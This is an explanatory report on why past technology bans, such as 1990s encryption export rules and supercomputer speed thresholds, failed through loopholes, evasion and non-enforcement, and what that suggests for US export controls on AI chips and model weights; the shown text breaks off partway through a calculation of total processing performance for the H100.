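# Why past technology bans failed in implementation, and what that predicts for AI compute rules

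## Technology bans, AI compute rules and what counts as failure

A technology ban is a rule that forbids people to make, sell, export, own or use a technology. Governments have tried such bans on strong encryption software, supercomputers, cryptocurrency mining, foreign drones and foreign apps. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of chips used for artificial intelligence, and some researchers have proposed stricter measures, up to a halt on training the most capable systems. Many of the older bans seemed comprehensive as written but failed to stop much of what they prohibited. Whether rules on AI chips will fail in the same way depends on why those bans failed and whether the same causes apply to AI chips.

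### When a licence requirement amounts to a ban

Modern technology bans usually take the form of export controls, though few are called bans. Under an export control, a seller needs government permission before sending goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls for goods with both civilian and military uses.

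A licence requirement counts as a ban when officials routinely refuse applications, because sellers who obey it mostly end up not selling. It would be odd to call US export licensing for China as a whole a ban, since agencies approved about 69.9% of applications in the 2022 budget year, according to testimony reported in the South China Morning Post's *US approved 70 per cent of export licence applications from China*. The rule for AI chips was stricter. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials reviewed most applications to send them to China with a "presumption of denial", which meant refusing unless the applicant made a case for approval.

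Counting refusals understates the effect, because firms that expect a refusal do not apply. When BIS softened its policy on some chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it predicted about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies apply more readily without a presumption of denial. Delay can have the same effect as refusal. The US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies trading with China and so has an interest in faster approvals, reported applications pending for one to two years. Most of the companies it surveyed said comparable licences used to take one to three months.

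A licence regime can also become a ban, or stop being one, without any change to its text. The clearest example is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not send controlled goods without a licence. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security decided applications worth nearly $560 billion involving listed Chinese companies. It approved $222 billion, or about 40%, so the ban was far from complete (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). From April to December 2025, it granted 16 new licences for companies on the list, mostly for unusual situations such as winding down a business, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

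### AI chips, training compute and why regulators chose them

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The best-known type, the graphics processing unit, was originally made for drawing images, and researchers started training AI systems on it in earnest around 2010 to 2012. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data. The standard measure of its size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general models at a given time, which have generally needed very large amounts of training compute.

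A regulator could in principle restrict an AI developer's access to data, algorithms or chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for restricting chips. Once someone publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. A chip, by contrast, does only one user's work at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it.

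Chips are also easy to count and hard to hide in bulk. Inspectors can measure their speed, for which US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), or operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in one place, with enough power and cooling to run them. Sastry and colleagues cite one estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the largest class, above roughly 100 megawatts, in 2023.

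The supply chain for advanced AI chips is also concentrated in a few firms. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. Each is a chokepoint, a stage of supply controlled by so few firms that restricting them restricts everyone. The American controls of 2022 used several at once. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the United States blocked the chips, then the software and machinery for making them, then the components for building the machinery.

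Compute rules have an important limit, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A trained model is a file that people can copy, leak or steal, and running a single copy takes far less hardware than training the model did. Rules on compute are therefore most effective before a model exists.

### Four kinds of AI compute rule

An AI compute rule restricts AI by limiting chips, access to data centres, or the number of operations used in training. Four kinds are relevant here, and they differ in what officials must monitor.

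Chip export licences govern where hardware goes, so officials have to track shipments. Hardware can also be used remotely without being moved, and limits on remote access restrict who may do so. A developer in Shanghai can rent time on chips in Malaysia without importing any, and the United States did not write a rule specifically for this until November 2026.

Legal duties triggered by training compute fall on the developer. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the US, a 2023 executive order set a reporting duty at 10^26 operations, as Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) describe in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. These duties forbid nothing, so they are not technology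 bans. They can still fail in similar ways, because they depend on a compute figure that regulators mostly take from the developer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical check on that figure in the EU, the US or the UK.

The remaining kind of rule, a cap or ban on training itself, has only been proposed. In one ambitious proposal that Ansari describes, chips would stop working after a fixed number of operations unless their owner obtained a new licence. The hardware for this does not yet exist in a form that could support a treaty.

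### US chip controls from October 2022 to November 2026

Export licences are the only one of the four with a long enforcement record, and that record is uneven. The entries up to August 2025 draw mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

- October 2022: BIS requires licences to send advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and restricts chipmaking equipment.
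- October 2023: In a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS catches chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits. It also covers companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor.
- January 2025: The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sets up a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries.
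- April 2025: The Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip modified for the Chinese market.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before full compliance falls due.
- August 2025: BIS approves H20 sales to China on terms that give the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- January 2026: BIS moves chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions.
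- May 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need licences. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the confusion to the announcement of May 2025.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access, adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand), and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

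The H20 alone went from unrestricted export to a licence requirement to approved sale in about four months. So whether the chip ban worked can only be judged for a particular chip in a particular month.

### Text, capacity and will

A ban can fail through loopholes, evasion or non-enforcement. A loophole is a gap in the rule's text that lets people get the result the rule was meant to prevent without breaking it. Evasion happens when people break the rule and hide the breach, and officials lack the capacity to find or stop them. In export control, the most common form of evasion is diversion, where a permitted buyer receives the goods and sends them on to a forbidden one. Non-enforcement happens when officials could apply the law but the government decides not to.

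Part of the capacity problem is that BIS checks few goods after shipment relative to the number of licence applications it handles. It handled about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, for goods of every kind, and carried out 1,786 post-shipment checks in fiscal year 2025, roughly six for every hundred applications. A more basic problem, according to Ansari, is that the chip controls assume somebody can verify who uses a chip after the sale and notice when it crosses another border, but do nothing to provide that ability.

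A government's will to enforce is harder to measure, and it can vary from rule to rule. In 2025 BIS imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties, up from about $16 million the year before, but for much of that year it did not apply the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations more than a year after BIS disowned it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

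The current case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, involves all of these. Megaspeed provides Chinese customers with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that export controls on physical goods did not cover such services, which would be a fault in the text. Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. If they are right, the company evaded the controls and continued to do so despite an investigation that the Commerce Department says it opened in 2024. When the Treasury Secretary complained in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company, President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

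Different kinds of failure need different remedies. Better drafting closes a loophole but does nothing about smuggling, which inspectors can catch. Inspectors can do little, though, if a president wants to relax the rules to get a trade deal.

### What would count as success

People who argue about whether a ban failed often use different standards. One is total denial, which means that none of the ban's targets get the technology. A ban might instead aim to delay their access, raise the price they pay, or limit how much they get.

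Official statements about the chip controls point mostly to the weaker standards. BIS wrote in 2022 that it meant to "limit" China's ability to obtain advanced chips. That September, Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Sullivan's standard concerns time, and the January 2026 rule adds one of scale by capping an exporter's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

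An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose a developer in a banned country would have bought 100,000 H100-equivalents, meaning enough chips of any type to match 100,000 of Nvidia's H100. Under the ban it gets 20,000 through smugglers, at $60,000 each instead of $30,000. It wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The time this takes is

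training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second).

With 100,000 chips that comes to 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 20,000 it comes to 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

If the ban was meant to keep the developer from getting any chips, it failed, because 20,000 got through and the developer trained its model. The ban delayed the model by 116 days, which is enough if the government wanted three months but not if it wanted two years. It also made the developer pay $1.2 billion for chips worth $600 million on the open market. The ban did rather well at limiting scale, since the developer can do two such training runs a year instead of twelve and has a fifth of the hardware it would otherwise have had for serving customers afterwards.

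Which of these standards is right depends on the harm. An 80% cut is a large achievement if the worry is a rival's share of the world's computing power. But if the worry is that one particular model would be catastrophic wherever anyone trained it, a single successful run is enough to cause the full harm, and the value of the 116 days depends entirely on what people manage to do with them.

### Six questions to ask of an old ban

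The strength of an analogy between, say, encryption software and AI chips depends on the features they share. Six questions cover most of the features that matter.

1. Can the thing be copied? If one leaked copy can become a million, enforcement has to be perfect, and it never is. Chips pass this test easily, while trained models and published algorithms do not.

2. How few firms supply it? A government can supervise three manufacturers far more easily than three million users. AI chips do well here for now, though Ansari argues that the period in which so few firms can make them is coming to an end.

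3. How visible is its use? A big data centre draws a great deal of power and gives off heat. What is running inside is much less obvious, and a smuggled server in a rented rack looks like any other server.

4. How profitable is a breach? In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports, the legal maximum, equal to twice the value of the transactions. Take a seller who keeps half the sale price as profit. Against a fine of twice the price, breaking the rule pays on average whenever the chance of detection is below 25%. (Prison changes the sum, and so does losing one's reputation.)

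5. Are there substitutes? Buyers may turn to a rival product, as Chinese firms can with Huawei's Ascend chips, or link many weaker chips together, or find algorithms that need less compute. A substitute can wreck a ban by making it pointless. It can also rescue one by giving people a legal way to get what they wanted.

6. Who gains from enforcement? Rules last longer when somebody with money or votes wants them applied. Chip controls cost Nvidia sales, and the benefit to national security is spread over everyone. The 15% arrangement of August 2025 made this worse, at least on paper, because it gave the US government itself an income from saying yes.

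The answers interact, so a score out of six would be misleading. Having only one supplier helps little if buyers will accept a substitute, and high smuggling profits matter less when each shipment is the size of a lorry and someone is looking for it.

### The selection problem

The best-known bans are mostly ones that failed. Failed bans lead to court cases, black markets, political embarrassment and books, but few people write about a product that was never made because a ban worked.

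This distorts the apparent failure rate, possibly by a lot. In a hypothetical set of 100 technology bans, 30 fail, and historians write up 27 of the failures but only 7 of the 70 successes. Someone who read all 34 published cases would conclude that bans fail about 80% of the time, when the true rate is 30%.

Looking only at failed bans also makes it hard to tell why they failed. If every well-known failure involved a thriving black market, black markets will seem to be the cause, but bans that held may have had them too. The only way to tell is to compare the failures with bans that held, such as the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals. Even that comparison can mislead, because a ban on something few people wanted will hold however badly officials run it.

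The chip controls have the same problem on a smaller scale. Prosecutors announce the smuggled servers they find, but no count includes the servers they miss or the chips that the controls stopped Chinese companies from buying.

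## Controlling what can be copied: encryption export rules

For much of the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but it failed, mainly because anyone with a computer could copy the software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed strong encryption programs as munitions, and exporting them required a licence from the State Department. In a statement that appears in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, an official said that if such products spread, foreign intelligence targets could more easily keep information from the US government.

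Companies could export weakened versions of their encryption products more freely. Before 1996, the munitions list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. American firms that wanted foreign customers therefore sold a strong version at home and a 40-bit "export-grade" version abroad.

### Why a 40-bit key was weak

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. If the encryption method has no known flaw, an attacker has to try one key after another until the message becomes readable. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so for 40 bits the number is

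2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776,

or about 1.1 trillion. Each added bit doubles the search. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many. The longer key costs its user next to nothing, so there was little reason to make a 40-bit product except to satisfy the rule.

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney published a recording of a web session protected with a 40-bit key and challenged people to decrypt it. Two groups did so independently. The table gives the times for this and later public searches, taken from Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*. The 56-bit searches were against DES, the US government's standard cipher.

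| Challenge | Key length | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | 40 bits | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | 31.8 hours |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | 3.5 hours |
| January 1997 | 56 bits | about 90 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | 22 hours |

Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, ran the 3.5-hour search on about 250 idle university machines. Goldberg (1997) reported in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that they tested 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate, trying all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys would take 11 hours, but the right one turned up after about a third of them. The decoded message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." The same machines would have needed about 82 years to try every 56-bit key and 4 × 10^23 years to try every 128-bit key.

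A 40-bit limit was supposed to leave foreign messages readable to American intelligence. By 1997 it left them readable to students as well.

### How PGP left the country

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. A Senate bill that year contained a non-binding resolution in favour of building government access into secure communications equipment. Zimmermann said in a court filing, the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, that he wanted the public to have strong encryption before it became illegal. He published PGP only inside the United States, but it soon spread around the world. The Customs Service investigated him for three years on suspicion of illegal export, then closed the case in January 1996 without an indictment. By then PGP was, by his account, the worldwide standard for encrypted email, and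 convicting him would not have removed the copies already in circulation.

Meanwhile Zimmermann had found a more respectable way to get PGP out of the country. In 1995 MIT Press published its complete source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a $55 book in a typeface that a scanner could read. The publisher asked the State Department to confirm that the book needed no licence, and got no answer. Zimmermann heard informally that the agencies involved could not agree. They had been firmer with Phil Karn, an engineer who wanted to export a floppy disk containing source code from another printed book. They had treated that book as public but the disk as a defence article.

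The Commerce Department kept this distinction when it took over most encryption licensing in late 1996. Its rules exempted printed source code but not the same code on disk, and officials reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. In 1997 a group of activists used the exemption to export PGP 5.0. They bought the source code in 12 volumes, about 6,000 pages, and took it to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* reports that volunteers proofread the scanned code and posted it on a University of Oslo website that August.

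An apparently illegal copy was already on a server in the Netherlands before the scanning was finished. The same program was therefore exported both by evasion and through a loophole, and evasion was faster. The loophole was still valuable because it gave people and companies abroad a copy they could use with a clear conscience. Closing it would have meant requiring export licences for books, which was legally risky under the First Amendment.

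### Bernstein and source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein tested that legal question with a much shorter program, Snuffle, which he wrote as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The export rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this absurd, since a programmer could easily build an encryption system from a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly to demonstrate this. The code he submitted omitted the hash function and could not encrypt anything without one.

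The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code, a set of instructions in English, and the academic paper describing the method. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that source code was expression, even though it could be turned into a working program, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a "prior restraint", which American courts accept only with strict safeguards, and the export rules had almost none. Officials could refuse any application they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline for deciding applications referred to the President, and courts could not review refusals.

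Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought this mistook an occasional use of code for its main one. Most people who obtain encryption software want to encrypt things, and very few want to read it. In his view, exporting it was more like supplying a tool than making a speech. The majority held that having a function does not remove the protection code would otherwise have as expression. They gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that ordinary users run.

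The ruling never took effect because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. Before the rehearing, the government changed the regulations for the second time in the case. According to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Brausch, 2016), the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, and a district judge ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing to sue. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that a government lawyer had by then told the court that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules.

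A second appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled more cautiously in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but added that national security can outweigh that protection. It also sent the case back because the rules had changed. So the courts did not strike the controls down. The prospect of losing may well have led the government to relax them sooner, but the government also had other reasons to do so.

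### Foreign products and the retreat of 1996 to 2000

One of those reasons was foreign competition. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, with keys longer than the 56 bits of DES. Some foreign firms cited the weakness of American products in their advertising. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold software that rerouted bank customers' traffic from browsers limited to 40-bit encryption through a program with 128-bit encryption.

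The survey should be treated with some caution. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of it, and a count of products doesn't show how many people used them. Hoffman and colleagues themselves cite a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency. It found that American software still dominated world markets and that customers had no way to judge how strong a product's encryption was. But the survey did establish that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption without an American licence, which was rather damaging for a policy aimed at foreign intelligence targets.

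The government loosened the rules in stages. From late 1996, companies could export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they filed plans to develop "recovery" features, which would let someone other than the user obtain the key. Critics saw this as a back door, and foreign sellers told customers that every American product had one. A Senate bill would have gone further by lifting controls on American exports whenever foreign products offered the same strength, but it stalled after leaving committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

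In January 2000 the Commerce Department simplified the rules for most encryption exports. It still required product reviews before sale, reports after export, and licenses for strong encryption sold to foreign governments and militaries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The department now mostly monitored sales, and came close to banning them only for a few customers.

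### FREAK and Logjam: the weak versions return

The rules changed in 2000, but programmers had already built the weak modes into software, and many never took them out. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on the protocol that protects web connections. It worked like this:

1. A browser asks a website's server for a connection with strong encryption. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to one for export-grade encryption.
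2. The server still supports the old mode, so it sends back a 512-bit key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never requested one.
4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

The 512 bits here are not comparable with the 40 or 128 bits above, because an RSA key can be broken by splitting a large number into its prime factors, which is far easier than trying every possible value. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, using about 300 workstations and PCs, according to CWI's *Security of E-commerce threatened by 512-bit number factorization*. By 2015, doing so cost about $100. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that one team factored the key of the NSA's public website and could have inserted content there, although this gave them no access to the agency's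 network. Most servers kept the same export key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could pay to factor it once and use the result against many visitors.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to see how many servers still accepted the weak mode. On the day of the announcement, the share was 36.7% among encrypted web servers with browser-trusted certificates, 26.3% among all encrypted web servers, and 9.6% among the million most popular domains. Administrators could fix the problem by switching the mode off, and the share among servers with trusted certificates soon fell to 6.5%.

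Logjam followed in May. It exploited a flaw in the protocol rather than a browser bug, and it affected all the major browsers. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on keys that also had a 512-bit export version. After a week of calculation for one large prime number, an attacker could break each connection that used the number in about a minute. Valenta, VanderSloot and colleagues found in *Imperfect forward secrecy* that 82% of vulnerable servers shared a single set of numbers, so one week's calculation worked against all of those servers. According to Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), 8.4% of the top million domains were vulnerable, along with 3.4% of sites with trusted certificates and 14.8% of mail servers using the standard protocol for sending email.

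These figures are shares of servers open to attack, and nobody knows how often anyone attacked them. In a 2016 talk, *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian argued that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the regulations before engineers designed the protocol. That is probably right, but the export rules were only part of the cause. Browser makers also wrote the bugs, and server operators had fifteen years to remove a mode that no longer had any purpose. Still, the people exposed in 2015 included many Americans, whom the original policy had deliberately allowed to have strong encryption.

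### Did the controls buy time?

Defenders can argue that the controls were worthwhile even if they couldn't keep strong encryption from everyone, because they delayed its use by default. A spy could install PGP in 1992, but most people never install anything of the kind. As long as ordinary browsers and email programs came with weak encryption or none, intelligence agencies could keep reading a great deal of traffic.

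The best evidence for this comes from the policy's opponents. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the development and free flow of encryption. Goldberg complained that they had limited security for users at home as well as abroad, presumably because one weak version is cheaper to maintain than separate domestic and export versions. Both had reason to exaggerate the damage, but Commerce and the NSA did not, and their joint study also found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software.

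This evidence doesn't show how long the delay was, because we don't know when browsers and email would have become secure without the rules. Other things also held encryption back, such as the cost of certificates and slower computers, and most web traffic was still unencrypted ten years after the rules were relaxed in 2000. A delay of some years seems plausible for mass-market products. It was probably much shorter for the foreign governments and terrorists named in the official justification, since they had the strongest reasons to look for alternatives.

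The delay also caused lost sales, made commerce less secure and eventually led to FREAK. Whether the delay was worth these harms depends on what the intelligence agencies learned in the meantime, which remains largely secret.

### Which parts of AI resemble encryption

The nearest equivalent of PGP in AI is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. They are stored as an ordinary computer file. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in a little over two hours. Printing the weights and scanning them in Norway, as was done with PGP, would be impractical because it would take several hundred million pages, but the file would fit on a portable hard drive.

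In January 2025 the United States introduced an export control on AI model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It applied only to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS never enforced the control and formally removed it in November 2026, so its record is not evidence of whether such a control can work.

There is at least one reason to expect a control on model weights to do better than the encryption rules. Zimmermann gave PGP away because he wanted everyone to have it, whereas a company that sells access to a model has its own motive to guard the weights, since it loses money if they get out. The government also has only a few such companies to supervise. The control would, by design, have done nothing about developers who publish their weights. Theft is harder to deal with, because even one successful theft can't be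 undone.

Courts might also be more willing to uphold export controls on model weights than they were with the encryption rules. The judges in *Bernstein* protected source code because people write it to be read. Weights are numbers that people don't read for ideas, so they look more like object code, on which the court gave no view. A licence requirement for research papers and training code, however, would face the same problems as the encryption rules did in the 1990s, and a foreign developer would need them to train a comparable model with less hardware.

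A company can also keep its weights to itself and sell access over the internet, so a government can order it to cut off that access, which was never possible with PGP. According to a sponsored post by the training company QA on the website of ISACA, a professional association, a US directive in 2026 barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic turned both off for everyone, saying it had no practical way to sort users by nationality. The post is a vendor's account of an unpublished order, so its details are uncertain. If it is broadly right, a government can cut off access to a hosted model quickly and completely, but doing so can also cut off people the order didn't target.

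Selling access to a model, however, creates another way to copy it. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without obtaining the strong model's weights. For example, at $10 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100,000. Training the original may have cost thousands of times as much, and the developer gets some of the benefit without needing the chips for that training. It still needs chips to train and run its own model, so distillation weakens chip limits but does not eliminate their effect.

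In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Sources disagree about how much this matters. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, cited an unnamed US official who said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. So the main barrier for now is a contract, which a company can enforce by closing accounts if it can tell a rival's queries from those of other heavy users.

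China faces the same difficulty in controlling its own AI exports. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but the draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American rules of the 1990s denied encryption software this exemption, although most other software escaped control once it was publicly available. The Chinese draft thus avoids prosecuting people for exporting something that foreigners can already download. But it also leaves a gap, because it covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign company could apparently use that access to distil a restricted Chinese model without anyone applying for a licence.

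Chip controls can still work despite a level of leakage that would have made encryption controls worthless. Someone who obtains a fifth of the hardware gets only a fifth of the computing power, whereas someone who obtains one copy of a model's weights has the entire model. Stealing a chip's design doesn't help much without a factory that can make the chip.

FREAK still points to a risk in proposals to build licensing locks into AI chips. The locks would stay in the machines after the policy changed, as export-grade encryption stayed in servers. An attacker who learned to trigger them could shut down data centres that no government had meant to target.

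## Performance thresholds and products designed to fit under them

The 40-bit limit on encryption keys was a performance threshold, a number that determines whether a rule applies to a product. Regulators have set similar thresholds for supercomputers, AI chips and AI models. They are concerned with how people will use these things, but officials at the border can't tell how a computer will be used, while they can read its speed in the specifications. An exporter can check a number without asking anyone, and two officials looking at the same machine should reach the same answer.

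Thresholds fail in two main ways. Technology can advance until a threshold no longer separates dangerous products from ordinary ones, even when everybody acts in good faith. Firms can also design products to fall just below the threshold while keeping most of the capability the regulator wanted to withhold. Changing the threshold is the obvious remedy for the first problem, but it does much less about the second, because firms can redesign their products to fit the new threshold.

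### Supercomputers and the moving speed limit

In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of fast computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government wanted to keep them out of foreign weapons programmes, which could use them, for example, to simulate nuclear explosions. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Only a few supercomputers existed at the time, and American firms made almost all of them.

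The limit soon changed from 195, and from 1996 it varied by country. The later figures in the table are for civilian buyers in the group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Year of change | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

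The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. It had to rise because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit.

Officials based new limits largely on what would soon be on sale. In August 2000 they set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). The increase to 190,000 reportedly followed the launch of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 Itanium processors would have scored about that much. Officials again focused on availability when justifying that increase, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

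A 1998 law also required the President to consider the possible military uses of the newly permitted computers. GAO found this assessment inadequate. The President's report on the August 2000 change covered only 22 of the 172 military applications that a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified as running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The next increase raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS. Computers up to that limit could run all but four of 194 known military applications, according to *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (Westin, 2001), GAO's testimony to the Senate.

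By then the limit was too low for trade, because without constant increases it would have required licences for machines that companies expected to make in the tens of thousands every month. It was also too high for security, because almost every known military use ran on computers below it. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, about a quarter as powerful as the mass-market processors that came later. No single limit could have solved both problems. GAO fairly criticised the government for not working out what it was giving up, but did not show that a stricter limit would have held.

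### Clusters of permitted computers

The controls applied to individual machines, so a buyer could get round them by linking several that needed no licence. In a cluster, software divides a calculation among ordinary computers, which work on their parts at the same time and exchange results over a network. Twelve computers of 6,000 MTOPS each have a combined theoretical performance of 72,000 MTOPS.

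GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. An Indian computing facility on the Entity List advertised its own cluster design. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had warned a few months earlier that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

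Clusters were still an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without commercial software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. Westin added that a cluster's performance depends on the application. It works well for problems that split into independent parts, but may not if the parts constantly need each other's results. The controls may therefore have delayed foreign weapons programmes and made their work harder, though nobody measured by how much.

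MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine. It depended mainly on the processor's clock rate and ignored how fast the computer could fetch data from memory. In 1997 a group of officials, company representatives and academics found that actual performance could differ from the MTOPS figure by a factor of two. Officials kept using MTOPS because the 1998 law specified it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a replacement in December 2005, five years after GAO called MTOPS outdated and invalid.

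### How to calculate TPP

The American rules on AI chips rely on a similar measure, total processing performance. BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In a multiply-accumulate, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the work of training a model. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately.

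The H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. That is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so

TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

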